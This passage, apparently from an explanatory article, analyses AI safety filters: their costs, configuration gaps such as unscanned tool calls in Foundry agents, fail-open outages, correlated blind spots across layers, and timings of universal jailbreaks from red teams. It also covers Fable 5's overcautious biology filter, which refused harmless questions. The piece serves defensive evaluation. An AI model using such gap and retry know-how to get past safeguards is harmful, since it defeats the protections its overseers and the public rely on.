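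Typical delays also leave out the slowest requests. The Reflex-Guard classifier took 326 ms or more for the slowest 1% of requests, and one request to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the middle of the three large judges, took almost ten minutes. The network adds further delay. The smaller judge in *Our Own Jev* took 176 ms per session on its server, but about 1.1 seconds when the researchers called it from another machine.

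Microsoft says each Foundry scan adds a delay of about 50 to 100 ms. That is barely noticeable in a chatbot with one input check and one output check. An agent that also scans ten tool calls and their responses runs 22 checks, which would add 1.1 to 2.2 seconds.

In *Comprehensive benchmark for prompt injection detection across languages*, GuardionAI reports median delays of 169 ms for Microsoft's Prompt Shields, 381 ms for Google's Model Armor and 445 ms for Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails. One in ten requests to Model Armor took more than 1.5 seconds. GuardionAI reports 129 ms for its own competing filter. These timings also depend on how far the test machine is from each vendor's servers.

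The fastest filter can block too many harmless requests. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes how developers chose a model for an AI agent guardrail. The fastest candidate had a median delay of 81 ms but approved only 49% to 67% of harmless requests, depending on the test set. Another took 95 ms and approved 99% to 100%. The developers chose the 95 ms model because nobody would notice the extra 14 ms.

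### What each check costs

A model that only chooses a label can be much cheaper than one that writes text. Jev, which TypeSafe AI released in September 2026, returns choices, scores and yes-or-no answers with probabilities. *Jev offers a cheaper way to make AI decisions* (Witteveen, 2026) reports that TypeSafe charges $0.042 per million input tokens and nothing for output.

Benchmark Heaven's *Jev-class decision models* (2026) provides independent figures for 21 systems, tested on 534 general decisions that are not specifically about safety. Jev cost about 4 cents per 1,000 decisions, compared with 24 cents for GPT-5.6 Luna, 26 cents for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 59 cents for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Luna and DeepSeek scored higher for intelligence (97 and 96, against 90 for Jev), so part of the saving reflects Jev's lower quality.

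At those prices, one check on each of a million requests would cost $40 with Jev and between $242 and $594 with the three language models. A frontier model would cost far more. *Our Own Jev* gives a price of about $6.30 per 1,000 sessions, or $6,300 per million, though a session is usually longer than a single request.

In the base-rate example, a company can afford an expensive judge if a small filter checks all million requests first and passes only the 10,094 it flags to the frontier model. The second check then costs about $64 instead of $6,300, and 99% of users don't have to wait for it. If the judge also catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests, about 90 attacks and 100 harmless requests remain flagged. Almost half of the final alarms are then real attacks, compared with fewer than one in a hundred after the small filter alone. This is the best case, because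 two filters tend to share some of their mistakes. The five attacks that the small filter missed also never reach the judge.

Using the main model for the checks increases token use. *Quantifying the Safety Tax* (zihaoliu, April 2026) measured NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails in a set-up where every request required an input check, an answer and an output check. Average use rose 65%, from 656 to 1,084 tokens per request, with negligible added delay. The checks also blocked some requests needlessly, because the model tended to label a question unsafe in uncertain cases and the software treated that label as definite. This is one person's measurement of one configuration, so the 65% won't apply everywhere.

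### Anthropic's change to Fable 5's biology filters

Anthropic accepted a very large number of false alarms when it released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the safeguards as deliberately conservative and reports that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. They affected users with biology questions much more than this average suggests, because Anthropic had blocked almost all questions on the subject.

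A blocked question usually went to a less capable model, at first Claude Opus 4.8 and later Opus 5. Anthropic calls this a fallback. It makes a false alarm less disruptive, since the user still gets an answer, but some disruption remains. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that various users complained of harmless requests setting off the filters, and that some sessions stopped mid-task. According to AIChief's *Claude Fable Dodges the Powerhouse of the Cell*, which summarises a report by The Verge, the model would not answer even basic biology questions, and Anthropic told The Verge that the safeguards were intentionally "overly conservative".

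Fallbacks to Opus 4.8 also caused trouble for independent testers. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, recorded each fallback in a separate log entry, not in the answer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that testers had to search the logs to find out which answers had come from Opus 4.8.

On August 7, Anthropic announced that it had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company rewrote the classifier's constitution to specify allowed harmless uses in much more detail, consulted internal and external experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Anthropic expected far fewer fallbacks when people asked about lab results, symptoms or school biology, and said doctors and nurses would get more help with clinical work.

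Anthropic still blocked requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, along with others it considers dual-use, meaning the same knowledge could serve medicine or a weapon. Making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development, and said it would give professionals in these fields access through programmes that vet them first. It also kept a safety margin, so the classifier blocks some requests that are very likely harmless.

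Anthropic started so broadly because its tests had shown that Fable 5 could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon. It said the alternative was to delay the model for everyone by weeks or months. This is a reasonable argument if one missed request could contribute to a catastrophe, which would do more harm than annoying even a huge number of students.

The evidence that the change was safe is weaker. The 85% figure comes from Anthropic's own testing and measures the drop in fallbacks, nearly all of which were presumably triggered by harmless questions. If the old classifier diverted 100,000 questions, ten of them from people planning a weapon, and the new one diverts 15,000, the total falls by 85% whether the new classifier catches all ten or none. Anthropic says it checked that the classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use requests, but gives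 no figure for those the classifier misses.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) lists safeguards, along with price and data retention, among the subjects of customer feedback that the September model was meant to address.

### When the filter does not run

A filter can also fail because it never checks a text. Microsoft's documentation describes several ways this can happen in ordinary use.

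If Microsoft's filtering system is down or can't finish in time, the request completes without filtering. The application receives HTTP code 200 and an ordinary finish reason, as it would for an answer that had passed the filter. The only difference is an error in the "content_filter_results" part of the response, with the code "content_filter_error" and the message "The contents are not filtered". Microsoft advises developers to check for this error too, since the HTTP code and finish reason don't reveal it.

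The filters don't check the prompts and answers of audio models such as Whisper, which turns speech into text. Foundry's guardrails apply only to agents that a company builds in Microsoft's Agent Service, not to other agents that it registers in Foundry's control panel.

Some gaps come from how a company builds or configures its application. Microsoft says its guardrails work better when they can distinguish the parts of a prompt, so detection is weaker if a developer combines a web page and a customer's question in one block of text. A company can also switch a control to annotate mode while investigating false alarms and forget to switch it back, so the control blocks nothing.

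### An agent's guardrail replaces its model's

In Foundry, a company can assign one guardrail to a model and another to an agent that uses the model. The agent's guardrail then completely overrides the model's.

Microsoft illustrates this with a model that checks for violence at the High threshold and an agent that checks for it at Low. The agent has no violence control for tool calls or tool responses:

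| Scanning point | Model's guardrail | Agent's guardrail | What applies when the agent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| User input | High | Low | Low |
| Tool call | Does not apply to models | None | No scan for violence |
| Tool response | Does not apply to models | None | No scan for violence |
| Output | High | Low | Low |

Microsoft's labels are misleading because Low is the stricter threshold, so the agent is stricter than the model about user input and output. Its weakness is in the two rows between user input and output.

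Suppose the travel company sets up its agent this way, and a customer asks it to write a crime story set in Lisbon and post it on the company's blog. The request passes because it contains no violence. The agent writes a gory story and sends it to the blogging tool, but the filter doesn't scan that call for violence. The agent then tells the customer that the story is online, and this harmless message also passes. The story is now public, although both guardrails include a check for violence.

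Swapping the two thresholds would create a different gap. With Low on the model and High on the agent, the agent would let through mild and medium violence that the model's guardrail would have blocked, because the model's setting doesn't apply to an agent that has its own guardrail.

An agent without its own guardrail inherits the model's, so a company risks losing filters when it first assigns the agent one of its own. If the new guardrail adds a scan of tool responses but omits the model's protected-material filter, the agent loses that filter. Keeping the inherited guardrail isn't necessarily safe either, since Microsoft warns that guardrails applied only at the model level can leave an agent's tool calls and tool responses exposed. Scanning them requires controls at both points, and Microsoft's troubleshooting advice says the project must also have the preview features turned on.

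Some controls don't run on an agent, even if a developer adds them to the agent's guardrail. Two examples are spotlighting and groundedness detection, which checks whether the documents the model received support its answer. The gap matters most for spotlighting, because agents read so much text from strangers. The travel company could use spotlighting to mark hotels' web pages for a plain chatbot, but not for an agent that makes bookings.

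Microsoft partly addresses this with policies that require a minimum set of guardrail controls. These can help prevent someone from leaving out a control by accident, but they can't make an unsupported control work. A company can check more reliably by placing a harmless sample that should trigger the filter at each of the four scanning points and seeing where the filter responds.

### Failing open and failing closed

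A system fails open if it lets a request through when a check returns no result, and fails closed if it refuses the request. Microsoft's content filter fails open. This adds little risk for a service where attacks are rare. In the example of a million requests and 100 attacks, a filter that is unavailable 0.1% of the time leaves about 1,000 requests unchecked. Those requests include 0.1 attacks on average, compared with the five attacks the filter misses when it is working. Failing closed would block all 1,000 requests, nearly all of them harmless.

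The calculation assumes that attacks are no more common during an outage than at other times, and that a missed attack does limited damage. The second assumption is false for the system described in *PolicyGuard* (2026), which stops programmers from sending confidential data to an AI coding agent. Once the data has left the company, nobody can get it back. PolicyGuard therefore blocks the prompt if its classifier is unavailable, takes longer than ten seconds, or returns a verdict that the software can't read. The developers reason that a false alarm only inconveniences a programmer.

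Other vendors leave the choice to the customer. TrueFoundry, which sells software that connects applications to AI models, offers one setting that blocks traffic when the guardrail has an error, one that lets traffic through during an outage, and one that only logs. It recommends starting with the logging setting for agent traffic, which is sensible as long as the customer changes it later.

Defaults matter because many customers never change them. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes a product that decides whether an agent may take an action. Its documentation recommends failing closed wherever the product enforces rules, but its default is to fail open with an alert. A customer who turns on enforcement without changing that default gets a system that stops forbidden actions only while it can be reached. With the alert, the software records the gap to disk before the action goes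 ahead.

The vendor decides what happens during a filter outage if the filter is part of the model service, as in Foundry, but if an application calls the filter separately, the customer's own code determines the outcome, sometimes through an error handler written without safety in mind. A company comparing Microsoft's filters with Amazon's or Google's can test each one in its own application by making the filter time out and checking whether an answer still arrives.

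A company can make different choices for different tasks. In the product that *No Decision Without a Record* describes, each role that an agent acts under has its own setting, which can be stricter than the company's default but never looser. The travel company could let its agent keep searching for hotels during an outage but stop it from charging a customer's card until the filter is working again.

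## Do several layers together stop a determined attacker?

Every filter misses some attacks, so companies use several layers in the hope that one will catch what another misses. How well this works depends on whether the layers miss the same attacks.

Suppose three layers each miss 10% of attacks. If their errors are independent, an attack gets past all three only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time. Now suppose that 5% of attacks fall into a blind spot that all three share, perhaps because none of them can read a certain language. Each layer still misses 10% overall, so it misses about 5.3% of the other attacks. The share that gets past all three is

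0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.05

or about 5%, which is fifty times the first figure. A fourth layer with the same blind spot would make almost no difference.

OpenAI tries to keep its layers' errors apart. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company trains the model to respond safely to biology requests separately from training its classifiers, so that their mistakes are less correlated. The card also reports how often the system's monitor caught high-risk content in a deliberately difficult test set. The first three columns below turn those figures into miss rates, and the last is what independent errors would produce:

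| Subject | Missed in prompts | Missed in answers | Missed overall | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 12.3% | 10.3% | 5.2% | 1.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 25.1% | 20.2% | 19.4% | 5.1% |

OpenAI does not define "overall", but it most naturally means that the monitor flags either the prompt or the answer. If so, the two biology checks together miss four times as many cases as independent checks would. In cybersecurity, checking the prompt as well as the answer lowers the miss rate by less than one percentage point. The same monitor performs both checks, so it is unsurprising that they miss some of the same cases.

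### Trying again

A determined attacker doesn't stop after one failure. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts and a 95% chance in 3,000. A filter that stops 999 out of 1,000 attacks may therefore only delay someone who can automate the attempts.

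Real attempts aren't independent, which can help either the defender or the attacker. If the layers reliably recognise a certain request, a thousand attempts at it may all fail. But an attacker who finds a universal jailbreak can reuse it, and the original success rate no longer matters. The time it takes to find such a jailbreak is therefore a better measure of protection than the share of a fixed list of attacks that a system blocks.

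### What the UK AI Security Institute found

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has measured how long this takes for several leading systems. Its red team tries to obtain answers that the companies' policies forbid. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, states that the team found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. The answers it obtained were almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

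Finding these jailbreaks had become harder, at least in biology. The report compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first, using an already public weakness. The second took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. The Institute expects a novice would need far longer.

The increase is about fortyfold, but it comes from one pair of systems in one of the most heavily defended subjects. Protection elsewhere was much weaker. Simple jailbreaks that anyone could find still worked on some recent systems, and some answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. Davies, who leads the Institute's red team, reported in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that a jailbreak for biological misuse took five hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content, and that open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed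 ones.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone can run it. Whoever runs the model can turn off the filters around it and cheaply remove its tendency to refuse. The developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

The UK AI Security Institute found that more capable models were not reliably harder to attack. Differences in models' scores on a science test, used as a measure of capability, accounted for only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attack. A more capable model can even be easier to attack if it understands a language or code that its monitor doesn't. The Institute concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them.

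Tests in 2026 focused more on cybersecurity, and experts still succeeded within hours. The Decoder reports that the Institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the jailbreak worked on all the malicious cyber queries OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model acted as an agent over many turns. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the Institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

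OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July with safeguards it described as its most robust yet, including new classifiers that read the model's activations. In every round of testing before launch, the Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity, often within hours. Some worked throughout long tasks such as developing exploits, programs that take advantage of a security flaw. OpenAI reproduced and addressed the specific jailbreaks, but the Institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

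These hours overstate how quickly an outsider could succeed. The testers had the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, the reasoning of its safety monitor and immediate feedback on what the classifiers had flagged. A criminal would have none of this, but might have months instead of a few rounds of testing. In February, the Institute had also announced in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

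The results for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, look better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak that met its criteria, which required unlocking forbidden behaviour without making the model much worse at the task. But OpenAI, which had access to the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, did find new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits in its own searches. It says it has put mitigations in place for these.

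Part of the improvement is in the model itself. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the GPT-5.6 models. The 8.5% that Astra did not refuse would still have to get past the classifiers.

### Measuring the layers separately

The Institute's headline results are for whole systems, so they don't show how much each layer contributed. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) measured each layer's contribution on two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

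The defence has an input layer and an output layer, and needs no training. The input layer combines spotlighting, which here marks the user's whole message as data, with a reminder of the model's safety obligations. In the output layer, the same model reads its answer in a new conversation that contains only the answer and an instruction to look for harm. If it judges the answer harmful, the software sends a refusal instead. Both layers use the guarded model, so they are integrated checks, although the output layer has a clean context, like a separate filter.

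The researchers took 300 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set. They first tried one fixed prompt for each request, then used another language model as an adaptive attacker with up to ten attempts per request. An attack counted as a success if a separate classifier rated the answer as harmful enough. To measure false alarms, they used 250 safe prompts written to resemble dangerous ones.

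| Defence | Qwen: attack success, fixed prompt | Qwen: attack success, up to ten attempts | Llama: attack success, fixed prompt | Llama: attack success, up to ten attempts | Safe prompts refused (Qwen, Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% | 9.6%, 8.0% |
| Reminder only | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% | 10.8%, 22.8% |
| Spotlighting only | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% | 12.4%, 13.6% |
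| Both layers | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% | 19.6%, 25.6% |

The combined defence had the lowest attack success rate on both models, but the adaptive attacker still succeeded on 45% of requests with Qwen. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) reported the same pattern.

Most of the increase came from having more attempts, since the attacker's first try succeeded about as often as the fixed prompts did (within seven percentage points). With both layers in place, the attacker succeeded on 48 of 100 requests to Qwen when it could read the model's replies and on 41 when it could not, so making refusals less informative would probably not help much.

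Repeating an attack helped less than it would have if the attempts were independent. Ten independent tries at the fixed-prompt rate would have beaten the combined defence on 64% of requests with Qwen and 34% with Llama, but the actual figures were 45% and 11.7%. Success evidently varied by request, with some getting through easily and others failing every time.

On the fixed prompts, the input layer stopped more attacks than the output check, which examined only what was left. With Qwen, the input layer alone cut the success rate from 34.0% to 18.3%, and the output check then cut it to 9.7% by catching 26 of the 55 harmful answers that reached it. With Llama, the check caught only six of 18. A check that misses half of what it examines can still be useful if the earlier layer missed those cases for a different reason.

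Adding a second input defence to the first reduced attack success much less than adding the output check did. Adding the reminder to spotlighting lowered attack success on Qwen from 20.3% to 18.3%, but it would have fallen to about 14% if the two defences had failed independently. Both rely on the model obeying an added instruction, so a prompt that overcomes one can easily overcome the other. Bayoumi and colleagues also report that the adaptive attacker beat the reminder on 73% of the requests on which it beat spotlighting. This is weaker evidence of a shared weakness than it seems, because the attacker beat the reminder on 60% of all requests.

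When one layer decides whether another runs, a mistake by the first can leave the second unused. To spare harmless users, an earlier version of the defence used a classifier to examine each prompt and applied the input defences only to those it considered risky. The classifier passed 116 of the 300 harmful requests as safe, and these accounted for 73% of all successful attacks. The cascades that Anthropic and Google use to save computing power have the same weakness in principle, though their first stages are much stronger.

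The final version applies both layers to everything, which causes more false alarms. Refusals of safe prompts doubled on Qwen and more than tripled on Llama. Ordinary users would see far fewer wrongful refusals, since the test prompts were designed to provoke them. The output check caused only 16 of Qwen's 49 wrongful refusals and 4 of Llama's 64, so most came from the input layer. A developer might do better with the output check and a lighter input layer, but the study has no results for that combination.

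Fixed tests can also lead a developer to choose the wrong defence. With Llama, spotlighting and the reminder performed almost the same on the fixed prompts, but spotlighting let through nearly twice as many attacks as the reminder when the attacker could keep trying. The combined defence did better than the reminder alone on Llama, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

These results are weak evidence of how strong a commercial system is. The models had 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the output check was only as good as the model that performed it. None of the tested defences included a specialised classifier like Anthropic's. But the attacker was also a small model with just ten attempts, so a more determined one would have done better. The test takes about four minutes of computing per request on a consumer graphics card, so a company can run something similar on its own system.

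### The Claude Fable 5 case

In June 2026, a bypass of one company's filters led the US government to restrict access to a commercial model. On June 9, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 together with Claude Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model but has fewer safeguards. Only a small group of trusted organisations received Mythos 5, for defensive cybersecurity. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Fable 5 fell back to Claude Opus 4.8 for certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (training another model on Fable 5's outputs).

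Anthropic doubled the staff working on the cybersecurity filters in the month before launch and set the filters to block many requests that were probably harmless. This "safety margin" was meant to ensure that a jailbreak that got slightly past the filters would reach only low-risk material. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that more than 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak. Anthropic later said that its own teams, the US government, the UK Institute and private testers had together spent thousands of hours on testing.

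Researchers at Amazon nevertheless found a way past the filters. Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities for them and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. After the government learned of their report, it ordered Anthropic on June 12 to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it disabled the models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department, and describes the order as the first known use of export controls of this kind.

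Anthropic complied with the directive but objected to it. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that a narrow potential jailbreak does not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that if it did, no leading company could release a new model. The statement also says that the directive gave no specific details of the security concern.

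After two weeks of work with the government and Amazon, Anthropic published a fuller account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It had tested other models on the same problems and found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also found that every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. If so, the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere. This is a good argument that the bypass could do little additional harm, but it doesn't show that the filters worked as intended, since they were supposed to block the request.

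The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, and that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Anthropic admits that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*), but did not say how many more.

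The 99% figure is evidence that Anthropic fixed a known weakness. It provides almost no evidence of how well the classifier blocks other techniques, because Anthropic trained it to block this one. A classifier that had only learned to recognise the Amazon researchers' approach could score as well as one that had become better at recognising dangerous cyber requests in general. Even for the known technique, the figure doesn't measure what happens when someone keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who made a hundred attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

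A more informative test would use attacks that were not used in the repair. When OpenAI measured Astra's refusals, it took half of the attack prompts in each test from an attacker model whose prompts it had not used in training. Anthropic could also compare how long skilled testers need to find a new bypass before and after the repair.

Some outside evidence supports the filters as a whole. Anthropic says that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The department also lifted the controls it had imposed, which suggests that its officials were satisfied. At the end of June, Anthropic still knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, though it had said on June 12 that someone would probably find universal jailbreaks eventually.

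Part of the dispute was about how serious a jailbreak has to be before anyone should act. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic began drafting a common scale with four criteria:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do;
- how many different harmful tasks it works for;
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack;
- how easily other people can obtain it.

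Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on the first of these. A universal jailbreak that needed little skill and was already circulating online would score high on the last three. It would also score high on the first if the model was far ahead of its competitors. The scale would give companies and governments shared terms, but someone still has to assign the scores, and in this case the published assessment came from the company whose product was restricted.

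### What else slows an attacker down

The formula for repeated attempts assumes that a failed attempt has no consequences for the attacker. A company that runs its own model can impose consequences by watching for suspicious accounts. When an account reaches a certain level of risk, OpenAI may review it, apply stricter blocking, restrict its access to sensitive subjects or ban it. For accounts it considers higher risk, OpenAI also has Astra refuse most cybersecurity requests that could serve either attack or defence.

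If an attempt succeeds with probability p and each failure leads to a ban with probability b, the chance of succeeding before a ban is

p / (p + (1 − p) × b)

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and each failure a 1% chance of a ban, an attacker succeeds 9% of the time, compared with 63% after a thousand attempts without bans. With ten accounts, the attacker would succeed about 61% of the time. Bans therefore help most when new accounts are hard to get. They can also lock out legitimate security researchers, and OpenAI calls account-level enforcement a coarse tool.

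Monitoring needs records, so Anthropic began keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, though it said the policy had real drawbacks with customers. Reviewing conversations afterwards can reveal a pattern that no single message shows, but it happens too late to stop a dangerous answer. It therefore offers more protection against a long cyberattack than against someone who needs one piece of information about a weapon.

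OpenAI argues that serious cyber misuse requires dozens or hundreds of turns, and that the effort required of an attacker grows exponentially if each turn needs its own jailbreak. Suppose a task has 50 harmful steps and each has a 90% chance of getting past the safeguards. The chance of completing all 50 without a block is about 0.5%. But if the attacker can retry blocked steps, the whole task takes about 56 attempts on average, only about six more than with no safeguards. The argument therefore holds only if a block has consequences, such as ending the session or triggering a review. It also fails if a universal jailbreak keeps working across turns, as some of those that the Institute found for GPT-5.6 did.

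A jailbreak may make the model's answers worse, as two of the attacks on Anthropic's earlier classifiers did, but more recent results suggest that defenders can't count on this. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. With blocking turned off, the best one barely lowered the model's score on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, from 83.6% to 83.0%. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of tasks, and OpenAI reduced this to zero after further changes. The filters therefore stopped the attack even though the model could still do the tasks. The zero applies only to that jailbreak, much like Anthropic's 99%.

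Fixing jailbreaks quickly matters because one person's discovery can spread to thousands of users. Anthropic set up a programme to reward reports of cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform where researchers report security flaws. It also announced a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. OpenAI has a rapid-response team and retests old jailbreaks on new models. These arrangements work well for reported attacks, but an attacker who intends to use a jailbreak has good reason to keep it secret.

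An attack that works on one system may not work on another. Bayoumi and colleagues took the attacks that had beaten defended versions of Qwen and tried them on Llama with the same defences. Only 7% succeeded on a single try. An attacker who loses access to one system may have to develop new attacks for another. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because both models were small and the attacker had no chance to adapt the attacks to Llama.

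None of these measures protects an open-weight model running on somebody else's computer. There is no account to ban, and the person running the model can ignore every update. Building a model of a given ability also tends to get cheaper, so less protected systems eventually acquire abilities that only the leading ones had. The UK AI Security Institute therefore sees strong safeguards on the most capable systems as a way to gain time. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses, and governments can prepare, before dangerous abilities become cheap and widely available.
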